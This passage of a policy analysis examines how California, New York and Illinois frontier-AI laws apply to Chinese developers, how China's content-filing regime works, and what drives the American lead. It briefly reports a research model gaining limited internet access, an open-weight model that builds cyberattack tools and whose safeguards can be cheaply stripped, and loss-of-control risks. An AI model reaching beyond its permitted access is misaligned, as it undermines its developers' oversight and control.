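If the developer ignores the lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment, and it will generally accept the state's factual claims as true. The Attorney General would then not have to prove that the company used more than 10^26 operations, which is the hardest part of the case when the records are in China. A company that defended itself might need the Chinese government's permission to hand over those records.

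Collecting penalties is the biggest problem. The state can seize the developer's property in the United States, including payments that American customers or app stores owe it. If there is nothing to seize, the state would have to ask a Chinese court for help, and courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. The laws are therefore much more credible against a conglomerate than against a start-up. Alibaba listed its shares in New York in 2014, and Tencent owns or has invested in many American game companies. Moonshot and DeepSeek probably have much less within a state's reach.

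In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In response, the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. California and New York couldn't issue a similar order under their frontier laws, which rely on fines.

### Four cases

Suppose a Chinese developer has more than $500 million in revenue and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its duties depend on where it offers the model, and if any apply, the heavier ones do too.

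| Where the model goes | What the developer owes | What an American host owes | Could a state enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App or API sold to Californians | All of SB 53's duties | There is no host | Yes, if the developer has American assets or income |
| Open weights that an American cloud company serves | The same duties, on paper | Probably nothing in California; unclear in New York | With difficulty |
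| Sold only in third countries | Nothing in New York; probably nothing in California | There is no host | Almost certainly not |
| Used only in China | Nothing in New York; probably nothing in California | There is no host | No |

#### An app or API sold to Californians

On paper, the developer has the same duties as Google, from the safety framework to incident reports. This applies whether it sells access through its own app or through an API, which lets other companies' software use the model.

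If the developer also sells to New Yorkers, it must file a disclosure statement there from January 2027. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, and some former owners from the previous five years. That could be awkward for a Chinese developer. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), working with the House's China committee, reported that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with support from state investment funds and state-owned shareholders. Such a developer might prefer to risk the penalty for not filing, which is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

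New York is preparing to enforce its law. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Although a Chinese developer would be a politically attractive target, the state could collect penalties much more easily from an American one.

#### Open weights on an American cloud

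Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, so the developer must publish a transparency report even if it never sells anything to a Californian. A cloud company that downloads the model and charges customers to use it generally has no obligations under the law, since hosting a model doesn't make a company a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a report before "deploying a new frontier model", but doesn't say that the developer must have trained the model itself. Read literally, the clause would require Google, which trains frontier models and runs a cloud business, to report on a Chinese frontier model it served, but would exempt a cloud company that trains no models. Legislators probably didn't intend this, because the report includes summaries of assessments made under the developer's own framework.

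The New York register raises a similar problem. The duty to register falls on large frontier developers, but the penalty applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure. The Act doesn't define "large frontier model". An American company hosting a Chinese model could argue that it had no duty to file, while the state could argue that the company was operating an unregistered model. If the state won, the company would be penalized for the Chinese developer's failure to register. New York could settle the question by regulation.

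The law is harder to enforce against a Chinese developer that posts its weights online than against one that sells subscriptions. Posting weights on a website open to anyone in the world creates a weaker connection to California, and an American host may owe the developer no money that the state could seize.

But the connection may be growing stronger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can keep selling API access and subscriptions while other companies host Kimi K3. The House Homeland Security Committee also found that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A paid licence with a Californian company would give California a stronger claim to jurisdiction and a payment it could seize.

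Once a developer releases a model's weights, no penalty can recall them. The committee reported that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing power. If the model is above the compute threshold, SB 53 required a report on its risks, but the report would not have stopped anyone from downloading the model.

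This case probably matters more to American businesses than the other three. The committee concluded that companies across the economy already use Chinese open-weight models widely, although much of that use is hard to track. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash is moving what its chief technology officer called "lower-level work" to Kimi because it is cheaper and does the work better.

#### A model sold only in third countries

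If a Chinese developer sells its model in Brazil and Indonesia but blocks American users, the RAISE Act doesn't apply to the model. The text of SB 53 has no such exception, but a California court would very probably decide that the state can't regulate those sales.

An American company that developed a model in San Francisco and released it only in Brazil would still need a transparency report under California law. This adds little work when a company launches a model worldwide, because the same report covers every country. But the report has to be ready before the first release anywhere, while a Chinese competitor can launch in Brazil without one.

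#### A model used only in China

Neither state could enforce anything against the developer for selling the model to Chinese customers or keeping it for its own engineers.

SB 53 requires developers to summarize the risks from internal use of their "frontier models". If a Chinese developer sells an older frontier model to Californians, the law doesn't exclude a new one that its engineers are using in Hangzhou. New York's territorial clause would exclude that model. Even if California could demand the summary, it would have almost no way of knowing whether the developer had been honest. Hiding a risk from the state is much more dangerous for an American company, because its safety staff mostly work where SB 53 protects them if they report a violation.

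### Does the same rule for everyone leave competitors where they were?

Defenders of these laws can argue that a rule applying to every seller gives no seller an advantage. This is true of sales in California by companies above the thresholds. If Google and Alibaba each need three days to finish a transparency report, both reach Californian customers three days late, and neither gains an advantage.

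Even when a Chinese developer complies with SB 53 in California, the law can shorten the American lead. Alibaba can launch in China on schedule and publish its report three days later, when it enters California. Google can't avoid the wait by launching in another country first, because SB 53 requires the report before Google deploys the model anywhere. Google's model is therefore three days late everywhere, which cuts a 64-day lead to 61 days, although competition in California is unaffected.

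The claim that the laws treat everybody alike is weaker still for the Chinese models that Americans use most. Moonshot and DeepSeek are probably below the compute threshold, so their models can compete with covered American ones without any of the duties. If a future Kimi model passes the threshold and Moonshot hasn't published the required report, a Californian business could still rent the model from an American host, which owes no report itself. Equal treatment is therefore mostly theoretical today, though it will become more relevant if Alibaba or ByteDance sells models above the threshold directly to Americans.

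Unequal treatment of internal use could affect capability the most, since developers use their best models to help build the next ones. American developers have to assess that use under their frameworks and send summaries to the state, while a Chinese developer that sells no frontier model in America does not. But developers don't have to stop work to send a summary, so the duty takes up staff time without necessarily delaying the American company.

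Opponents of the laws are right, then, that the burden is unequal. But even if Chinese developers escape the laws completely, American developers are delayed relative to them only by as long as the laws delay American work.

### What Chinese developers have done so far

No Chinese developer appears to have published a safety framework under SB 53 or announced that it has registered in New York. This is only weak evidence that they are ignoring the laws, because Moonshot and DeepSeek may have no obligations under them, and Alibaba keeps its compute secret, so it is unclear whether they apply to it. New York also doesn't require any developer to be registered until 1 January 2027.

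After that date, New York's published list of filers will be more useful evidence. If a Chinese developer said that a model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, sold it to New Yorkers and did not appear on the list, it would be openly disregarding the Act.

Chinese developers have also taken little part in the voluntary commitments that preceded these laws. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but METR credited twelve companies with a published safety policy in December 2025, and none was Chinese. DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary Chinese standard on the security of generative AI services. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) notes that the standard covers training data, models and safety assessments, but doesn't mention frontier risks. A company in this position would have more new work to do under SB 53 than Anthropic or Google,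 if California could make it comply.

### American restrictions on Chinese models

Chinese developers face obstacles in the United States that American developers do not. The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off a debate about banning Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Officials preferred options short of a ban, including cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchases, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory. There was still no general commercial ban in mid-October (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

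Congress is considering stricter limits on government use:

- The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill from 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models. It would also cover software that American companies build on them.
- The Senate's proposed defense authorization bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to prohibit models from developers including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. It would cover models substantially derived from theirs, so renaming or fine-tuning one would not get around the ban.

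Neither bill had become law when Zhou wrote. If they pass, they will affect competition for federal customers far more than SB 53 does, because a Chinese developer can satisfy SB 53 by publishing documents but could not avoid a ban that way. An American start-up that builds on Kimi would have to replace the model or give up federal sales, and Zhou expects some government contractors and regulated businesses to avoid Chinese models as a precaution.

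The other main tool is the Commerce Department's Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The list mainly restricts what Americans may export to a company, so ChinaTechNews.com's description of a listing as effectively blocking American access to the company's technology is misleading for open weights. Zhipu is already on the list, and anyone can still download its models. A listing could make it harder for a developer to get American chips and software, which might slow its research, but it would not remove its published models from the American market.

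Restrictions on buying Chinese models protect American sales more than the American lead in capability. A federal agency that can't use Kimi may pay for Claude or GPT instead, but Moonshot's researchers can continue their work. Moonshot would lose some income, though probably not much from Americans who run its published weights for free. The House committee found that no American open-weight model offers what the market wants at a comparable price, so broader restrictions could raise costs for American businesses that now depend on Chinese models.

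The committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, Chinese developers would have fewer American sales that state laws could regulate, but they could keep developing the models at home.

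## What China requires of its own developers

Before a company can offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China, it has to satisfy the internet regulator, which can test the model and delay the launch. California, New York and Illinois have no similar requirement. President Trump was therefore wrong to suggest that Chinese developers face no comparable restraints, at least for public services. He was closer to the truth about research, because China's rules mostly don't apply to a model until its developer offers it to the Chinese public.

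The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is mainly concerned with political and other unlawful content, whereas the American state laws address catastrophes, so it is hard to rank the two systems by strictness. Their effect on the American lead depends on how long each delays the developers it covers.

### How the rules built up

China started with recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online. Since March 2022, companies have had to register those that could influence public opinion. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024, notes that companies had ten working days after launch to register, which suggests that officials had a simple register in mind. In January 2023, rules on synthetic text, voices and images extended the register, as the law firm Han Kun explains in its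 guide to Chinese AI regulation (解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*).

The most important rules for chatbots are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The CAC and other agencies published them on 13 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's New AI Regulations*. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice covers almost any chatbot or image generator open to the public.

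The April 2023 draft also covered research and development. The final version does not apply to companies or universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. That change probably did more than any other to protect Chinese developers' research from delay.

The Measures don't explain how safe a model has to be. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, addressed this in February 2024 with a technical document, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), which SESEC describes as setting a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. The national standard that succeeded it, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers testing in much more detail. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft it. The standard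 is formally a recommended one, but it supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would have trouble completing its filing.

Since 1 September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both with a notice that people can see or hear and in the file's metadata. By February 2026 the authorities were cracking down on false information posted without these labels, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

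An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new article on AI mostly commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, setting ethical rules and improving risk monitoring. The higher fines matter more to developers. A company that fails to stop prohibited content can now be fined up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, if the consequences are especially serious.

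### One chatbot's route to the public

Under the national standard, a Hangzhou start-up that wants to launch a text-only chatbot in China has to vet its training data before training begins. It must check a random sample from each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, before collecting anything. If more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or "unhealthy", it can't use that source. It must check again after collecting the data, then filter whatever is left.

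Filtering doesn't take much computing power. A classifier makes about two calculations per parameter for each token. Running one with 100 million parameters over DeepSeek-V3's entire training set would therefore take

2 × 100 million × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^21 operations,

or roughly a thousandth of what the training took. A failed data check could cost far more, because the start-up can't easily remove bad data from a model it has already trained.

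The start-up also needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including age discrimination, leaked trade secrets, breaches of privacy and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. It needs another 500 questions that the model should refuse, and 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, ethnic groups and gender. It also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it must update every week.

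The standard sets these pass marks:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
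| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last test prevents the start-up from passing by making the model refuse everything sensitive. The start-up also has to aim slightly above the pass marks, since luck affects which questions come up. A model that gives acceptable answers 91 percent of the time would fail a 1,000-question test about one time in eight. At 92 percent, the chance of failing falls to about 1 percent.

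For a text-only model, people have to check about 5,600 items in these tests. At two minutes each, that is roughly 190 hours, or a week's work for five people, so the tests shouldn't take long, although preparing for them might.

The start-up next makes two filings. It registers its algorithm, which the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed described as largely a formality. It then files the model itself, which is much harder. The start-up sends the provincial office of the CAC the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the keyword list, the test questions and a report on the company's own tests. It also creates accounts so that officials can try the model before launch.

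If officials don't like the model's answers, the start-up adjusts the model and the officials test it again, sometimes several times. The national CAC also reviews the filing. The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only forwarded documents, and some said the CAC used outside agencies for the tests. One lawyer pointed out that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but that also means it can be stuck for a long time.

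Once the filing is complete, the start-up can launch its chatbot but must display the model's name and filing number. If it had built the chatbot on someone else's filed model, it would only have needed to register with the local office, which is still more than the American state laws require of most such companies.

Scholars disagree about whether to call this a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies only had to register their assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who thought officials treated registration "more like a licensing regime". Sheehan's description fits the large-model filing better. The Measures don't mention a licence, but a company can't launch until officials finish testing its model, so in practice it needs their approval.

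### How long filing takes

The CAC doesn't publish application dates, so nobody outside the government can calculate a typical wait. The only estimates come from consultants, who have some reason to make the process sound slow. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026) gives three to six months for the large-model filing, including provincial and national review. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* gives up to 40 working days for the algorithm registration. Lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise said the procedure kept changing.

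Baidu showed its Ernie Bot to invited users on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public 168 days later, on 31 August, after getting approval. That wait is not a clean measurement of how long filing takes, because the Interim Measures were not yet in force for most of it. Baidu and several other leading developers had approval within 16 days of the Measures taking effect, but they had presumably been talking to officials for months, so this is only modest evidence that favoured companies can get approval quickly.

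The other case involves an American company, Apple, which released Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024 but did not complete the filing to offer it on phones in China until July 2026, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* Apple also needed a Chinese partner to provide models, so filing explains only part of the 21-month gap. By November, Apple had completed a filing to extend the service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

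The number of completed filings is much better documented. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 new filings in 2025 and a total of 748 by the end of that year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* reports 48 in January and February 2026, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 124 in July and August. The latest official notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the total at 1,245 filed services on 31 October, plus 955 locally registered applications.

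| Period | New filings | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 37 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 24 |
| March–June 2026 | 192 | 48 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 62 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 67 |

The March–June figure is the difference between the published totals. Filings have clearly sped up, but that doesn't mean each company waits less, because more companies may be applying and the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024 the news site 36Kr estimated that about 45 percent of China's 305 models had been filed. Bit Wise notes that some of the rest belonged to research institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

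### Does every new model have to wait?

Filing probably delays each new Chinese model by much less than the three to six months the consultants estimate. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Anthropic released the model it matched. If filing had delayed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 90 days, Moonshot would have had it ready 26 days before Anthropic's release, which is hard to believe.

One likely reason is that developers file a service and then upgrade the model behind it. Under the national standard, companies are supposed to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but the standard doesn't mention a new government review. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported a change to only one existing filing in September and October 2026. If developers had to amend a filing for every upgrade, there would probably be many more changes, since Moonshot alone moved from Kimi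 K3 in July to Kimi K3.1 Pro by early November. However, some upgrades may be among the 133 new filings.

Open weights are another possible reason. The Interim Measures regulate services offered to the mainland public and don't mention weights, so a developer can probably publish weights on a foreign website before it finishes filing a chatbot in China. Bit Wise also thought companies might launch products overseas while they waited. In either case, the public comparisons would count the foreign release, so the Chinese filing wouldn't affect the measured lead.

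The delay could be serious for a new company with no filed service. It can't earn money from Chinese consumers until it completes the filing, and in the meantime it learns less about how people use its model. This is now less of a problem for established developers. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Zhipu and Moonshot all had services on the CAC's first consolidated list of 117, according to AppInChina.

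### What Chinese developers can do without filing

A Chinese laboratory can train a model, test it and use it to write code for the next one without filing anything under the Interim Measures, as long as it doesn't offer the model to the mainland public. The Measures also don't require it to report on risks from internal use, whereas SB 53 requires this of large developers.

The exemption only partly helps a company that plans a public launch, because the company must choose training data that will pass when it files. China's content rules therefore affect development before the launch. SB 53 places no such limits on training data, and the state laws mostly require documents about development.

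Some of the standard's data rules are also demanding on paper. When inspectors sample 4,000 items of training data, every item that contains personal information needs the person's consent or another legal basis. Developers train on trillions of words from the internet and can't plausibly ask everyone mentioned in them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and rapid releases in China's AI industry. The actual burden on Chinese developers is therefore probably lighter than the text suggests.

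Chinese officials enforce the country's AI rules on a large scale. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, they took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to Merits & Tree. Most of these products were presumably small applications rather than frontier models, so the campaign is weak evidence of how strictly officials treat DeepSeek or Alibaba.

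### Comparison with the state laws

The table compares the rules as they stand, including duties in New York and Illinois that have not started yet.

| | China | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any company offering the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence opinion | Frontier developers, with most duties for large ones | As in California | As in California |
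| Approval or disclosure | Approval in practice | Disclosure | Disclosure and a register | Disclosure, a register and an annual audit from 2028 |
| Timing | Before public launch | Transparency report no later than release | As in California, after registration | As in California, after registration |
| Content controls | Tests for 31 kinds of risk, plus labels | None | None | None |
| Catastrophic-risk duties | No specific tests in the filing standard | Safety framework, risk summaries and incident reports | As in California | As in California, with the framework from 2028 |
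| Internal use | Largely exempt | Risk summaries for the state | As in California | As in California |
| Penalties | Correction orders, suspension, and fines under several laws | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

China's rules cover far more companies than the American state laws do. A start-up with ten employees and no revenue has to file a public chatbot with regulators in China, while in California it would have no duties unless it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Complaints that regulation burdens small AI companies therefore apply much better to China than to the three American states.

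Chinese penalties also give companies more reason to be careful. The 10 million yuan maximum under the Cybersecurity Law is close to California's $1 million, but serious violations of the personal information law can bring fines of up to 5 percent of a company's previous-year revenue. Officials can also suspend a service, which none of the American frontier laws allows. A month without customers would hurt a subscription company far more than a fine of this size.

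The American laws require more on catastrophic risk. None of the 31 risks in China's filing standard specifically concerns biological weapons, major cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control, though a few are broad enough to overlap with them. A company could score well on political content and pass without testing whether its model helps people make a pathogen.

China discusses these dangers mainly in guidance. In September 2026 the government published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The 2025 version already covered loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Such a framework can influence later standards, but it doesn't require a company to delay a release. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*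 (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the authorities are also building a safety benchmark for large models. The benchmark deals with problems such as data leaks and false answers.

### Are China's rules easier to plan for?

OpenAI's Chris Lehane and others have argued that inconsistent state rules burden American companies but not Chinese ones. One reply is that Chinese developers have plenty of rules of their own. A better version of the argument is that, even so, one national system is easier to plan for than several state ones.

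China still has no national law specifically on AI, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November. A chatbot developer has to follow separate rules on algorithms, synthetic content, generative AI and labels, along with general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Special rules for AI that imitates human companions have also applied since July 2026. Two filing systems operate side by side, and lawyers told Bit Wise that experiences differed between companies and from month to month. By contrast, a developer in San Francisco can read the California, New York and Illinois laws, which use nearly the same definitions, and know what it has to do by its release date.

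The main advantage of a national regulator is that it can change its rules quickly. When the CAC couldn't keep up with security reviews for data exports, it relaxed them nationwide in spring 2024. That August its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process for large models and reduce companies' compliance costs. If the American state laws turned out to delay models, three legislatures would have to amend them, or Congress would have to override them.

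Chinese officials can tighten rules as quickly as they can relax them, which also makes the system less predictable. A company with good connections may not mind, but a developer without them would probably find it easier to plan around three similar published laws than one regulator's private judgment about whether a model's answers are acceptable. China's unified system could plausibly give its developers an advantage in the future if American state laws start to conflict, but there is little evidence that it does now.

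### The AI law Beijing has promised

On 3 November 2026 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. Wang Ruomeng, one of its officials, also announced plans for safety standards and ethical rules covering the entire life cycle of AI, as Beijing Daily's *国家发展改革委：加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法，明确合规边界* (2026) reports. Wang said the government would encourage developers to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities themselves. Such disclosures and reports would be closer to the duties in SB 53 than anything in China's current filing standard.

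Other parts of the plan would make compliance easier. Wang promised transition periods, clearer requirements, more help for companies, and "regulatory sandboxes", which let them try new products under supervision with more room for mistakes. Government departments would also accept each other's reviews more often. That promise suggests companies sometimes have to prove the same thing twice, which is the complaint American developers make about having several state laws.

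China has promised an AI law before. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* reports that the State Council planned in June 2023 to send a draft to the national legislature, and that several sources then expected a first version in late 2024 at the earliest. The planning agency made a similar pledge in July 2026, according to MLex's *China targets AI infrastructure bottlenecks, pushes AI law under new 5-year plan* (2026). *中国给AI装上"安全阀"* (2026), an article on the Phoenix news site, calls the November plan one of the world's most comprehensive frameworks for AI safety, but that description is generous because the plan only states intentions.

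The plan could lengthen or shorten the American lead. The current lead already reflects China's existing rules, but a change in them would move T_CN, the date on which a Chinese model reaches a given level. If Beijing made filing ten days faster for a model whose release was waiting on it, the lead would shrink by ten days without action by any American state. If Beijing required safety tests during training or before internal use, Chinese developers could lose time in work that the Interim Measures do not now regulate.

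## What sets the American lead and how small an effect could be seen

The size of the American lead depends mainly on chips, money and how much Chinese developers can learn from American models. A new Chinese law, or a state law that delayed American developers, could also change the lead, but these matter much less.

### Chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent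 of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or between 3 and 12 percent if only the Horinger estimate is uncertain.

The growth rate that Andreessen Horowitz cited for training compute, 4.1-fold a year, gives a rough way to express this gap as time. At that rate, 14-fold growth takes

365 × ln(14) / ln(4.1) ≈ 683 days.

The lead is only about a tenth of 683 days by Raschka's measure, so Chinese developers must be making up most of the difference in other ways. As followers, they can use methods others have already found, and they can also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity,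 although many companies presumably share it.

American export controls are the main reason China has so few chips of its own. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they say the controls limit its most important ways of catching up. One bottleneck is the fast memory that AI chips need. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's full report on Huawei.

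A change in export policy could therefore matter far more than a state law. The Council on Foreign Relations article *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 does arithmetic at about the same speed as an H100, so those sales would equal about 37 Horingers. The article argues for keeping export controls, but its estimate would have to be many times too high for the effect of those sales to be as small as that of a few days of paperwork in California.

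### Money and access to American models

Horinger cost about $6.4 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is roughly three times the combined annualized revenue that Huxiu reported for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, so none of them could easily pay for such a site from its sales. The same sum would pay for the deliberately oversized compliance team of 50 for 256 years. OpenAI and Anthropic together have about fifty times the revenue of the three Chinese companies combined, so they can spend far more on chips and researchers.

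Distillation narrows the lead because it lets a developer with fewer chips benefit from someone else's training run, so American developers have an interest in stopping it. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing a crackdown on distillation along with export controls. If the lead grew from 64 days to nine months, it would grow by about 210 days, or thirty times a seven-day legal delay. The nine-month figure is a forecast, and it may measure the lead differently from Raschka's.

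Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites these larger forces in reply to people who worry that safety rules would help China. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He supports three federal bills, including one on chip security. Anthropic would benefit commercially from tighter controls on its Chinese competitors, so he isn't neutral. But his arithmetic is sound, because a policy that delays Chinese developers by a month can offset many small delays at home.

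State laws could still do harm, since a seven-day relative delay would shorten the lead by seven days even if export controls had lengthened it by two hundred. The comparison mainly shows that anyone trying to protect the lead has more powerful tools than repealing SB 53, and that a state law's effect would be hard to detect among so many larger effects.

### Delays that state laws did not cause

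In 2026 the leading American developers accepted much longer delays than SB 53's paperwork seems likely to cause. None attributed the delays to state law.

| Measure | What it restricted | Length | Estimated effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal directive, June | Access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models by people who were not US citizens | Varied by model and customer | No published estimate |
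| OpenAI's pause, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | No published estimate |
| Anthropic's postponement, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Median of 2 to 3 days |
| Anthropic's waiting period, announced in November | Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days per model | Median of 2 to 4 weeks, if it continues |

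The June directive mostly concerned who could use Anthropic's existing models. It could cost the company sales without delaying its research, unless it also kept Anthropic's own non-citizen researchers from using the models. Although this federal restriction looks much harsher than SB 53, it might have lengthened the American lead by keeping Chinese developers from accessing models they could otherwise distill.

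OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning in August. The September pause directly interrupted development, so it is a better example of a measure that could shorten the lead. But OpenAI's staff could still analyze earlier results and plan the next run, so the lost time might well be less than 11 days.

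Anthropic's postponement of pretraining is the most informative case because outside forecasters have tried to model it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out several voluntary steps towards slower and more careful development. The company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial". Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

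The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modeled the same postponement and estimated that it would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

### How six weeks can become three days

Pretraining, the first stage of building a model, teaches it to predict text. Developers measure the result as pretraining loss, which falls as the predictions improve. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to do things such as write code and solve science problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this second stage. Anthropic can therefore keep improving models it has already pretrained while the next pretraining run is on hold.

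Those improvements can be large. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

Researchers also keep finding better methods. When Anthropic starts the postponed run in January, it can use what its staff learned in the meantime, so the model may be better than the one it would have trained in November. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls such unused progress an "overhang" and warns that a developer could grow very quickly once a limit on pretraining ended, returning close to its earlier trend.

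A simplified calculation shows how these effects combine. It is not the AI Futures Project's own model. Let P be the length of the pause, w the share of progress that depends on the paused work, and c the share of the loss that the developer later recovers. The lasting delay is then

P × w × (1 − c).

If pretraining accounts for a fifth of progress during a 42-day pause (w = 0.2) and the developer later recovers 70 percent of what it lost (c = 0.7), the lasting delay is 42 × 0.2 × 0.3, or about two and a half days. If the pause stopped all research (w = 1) and the developer never caught up (c = 0), the delay would be the full 42 days.

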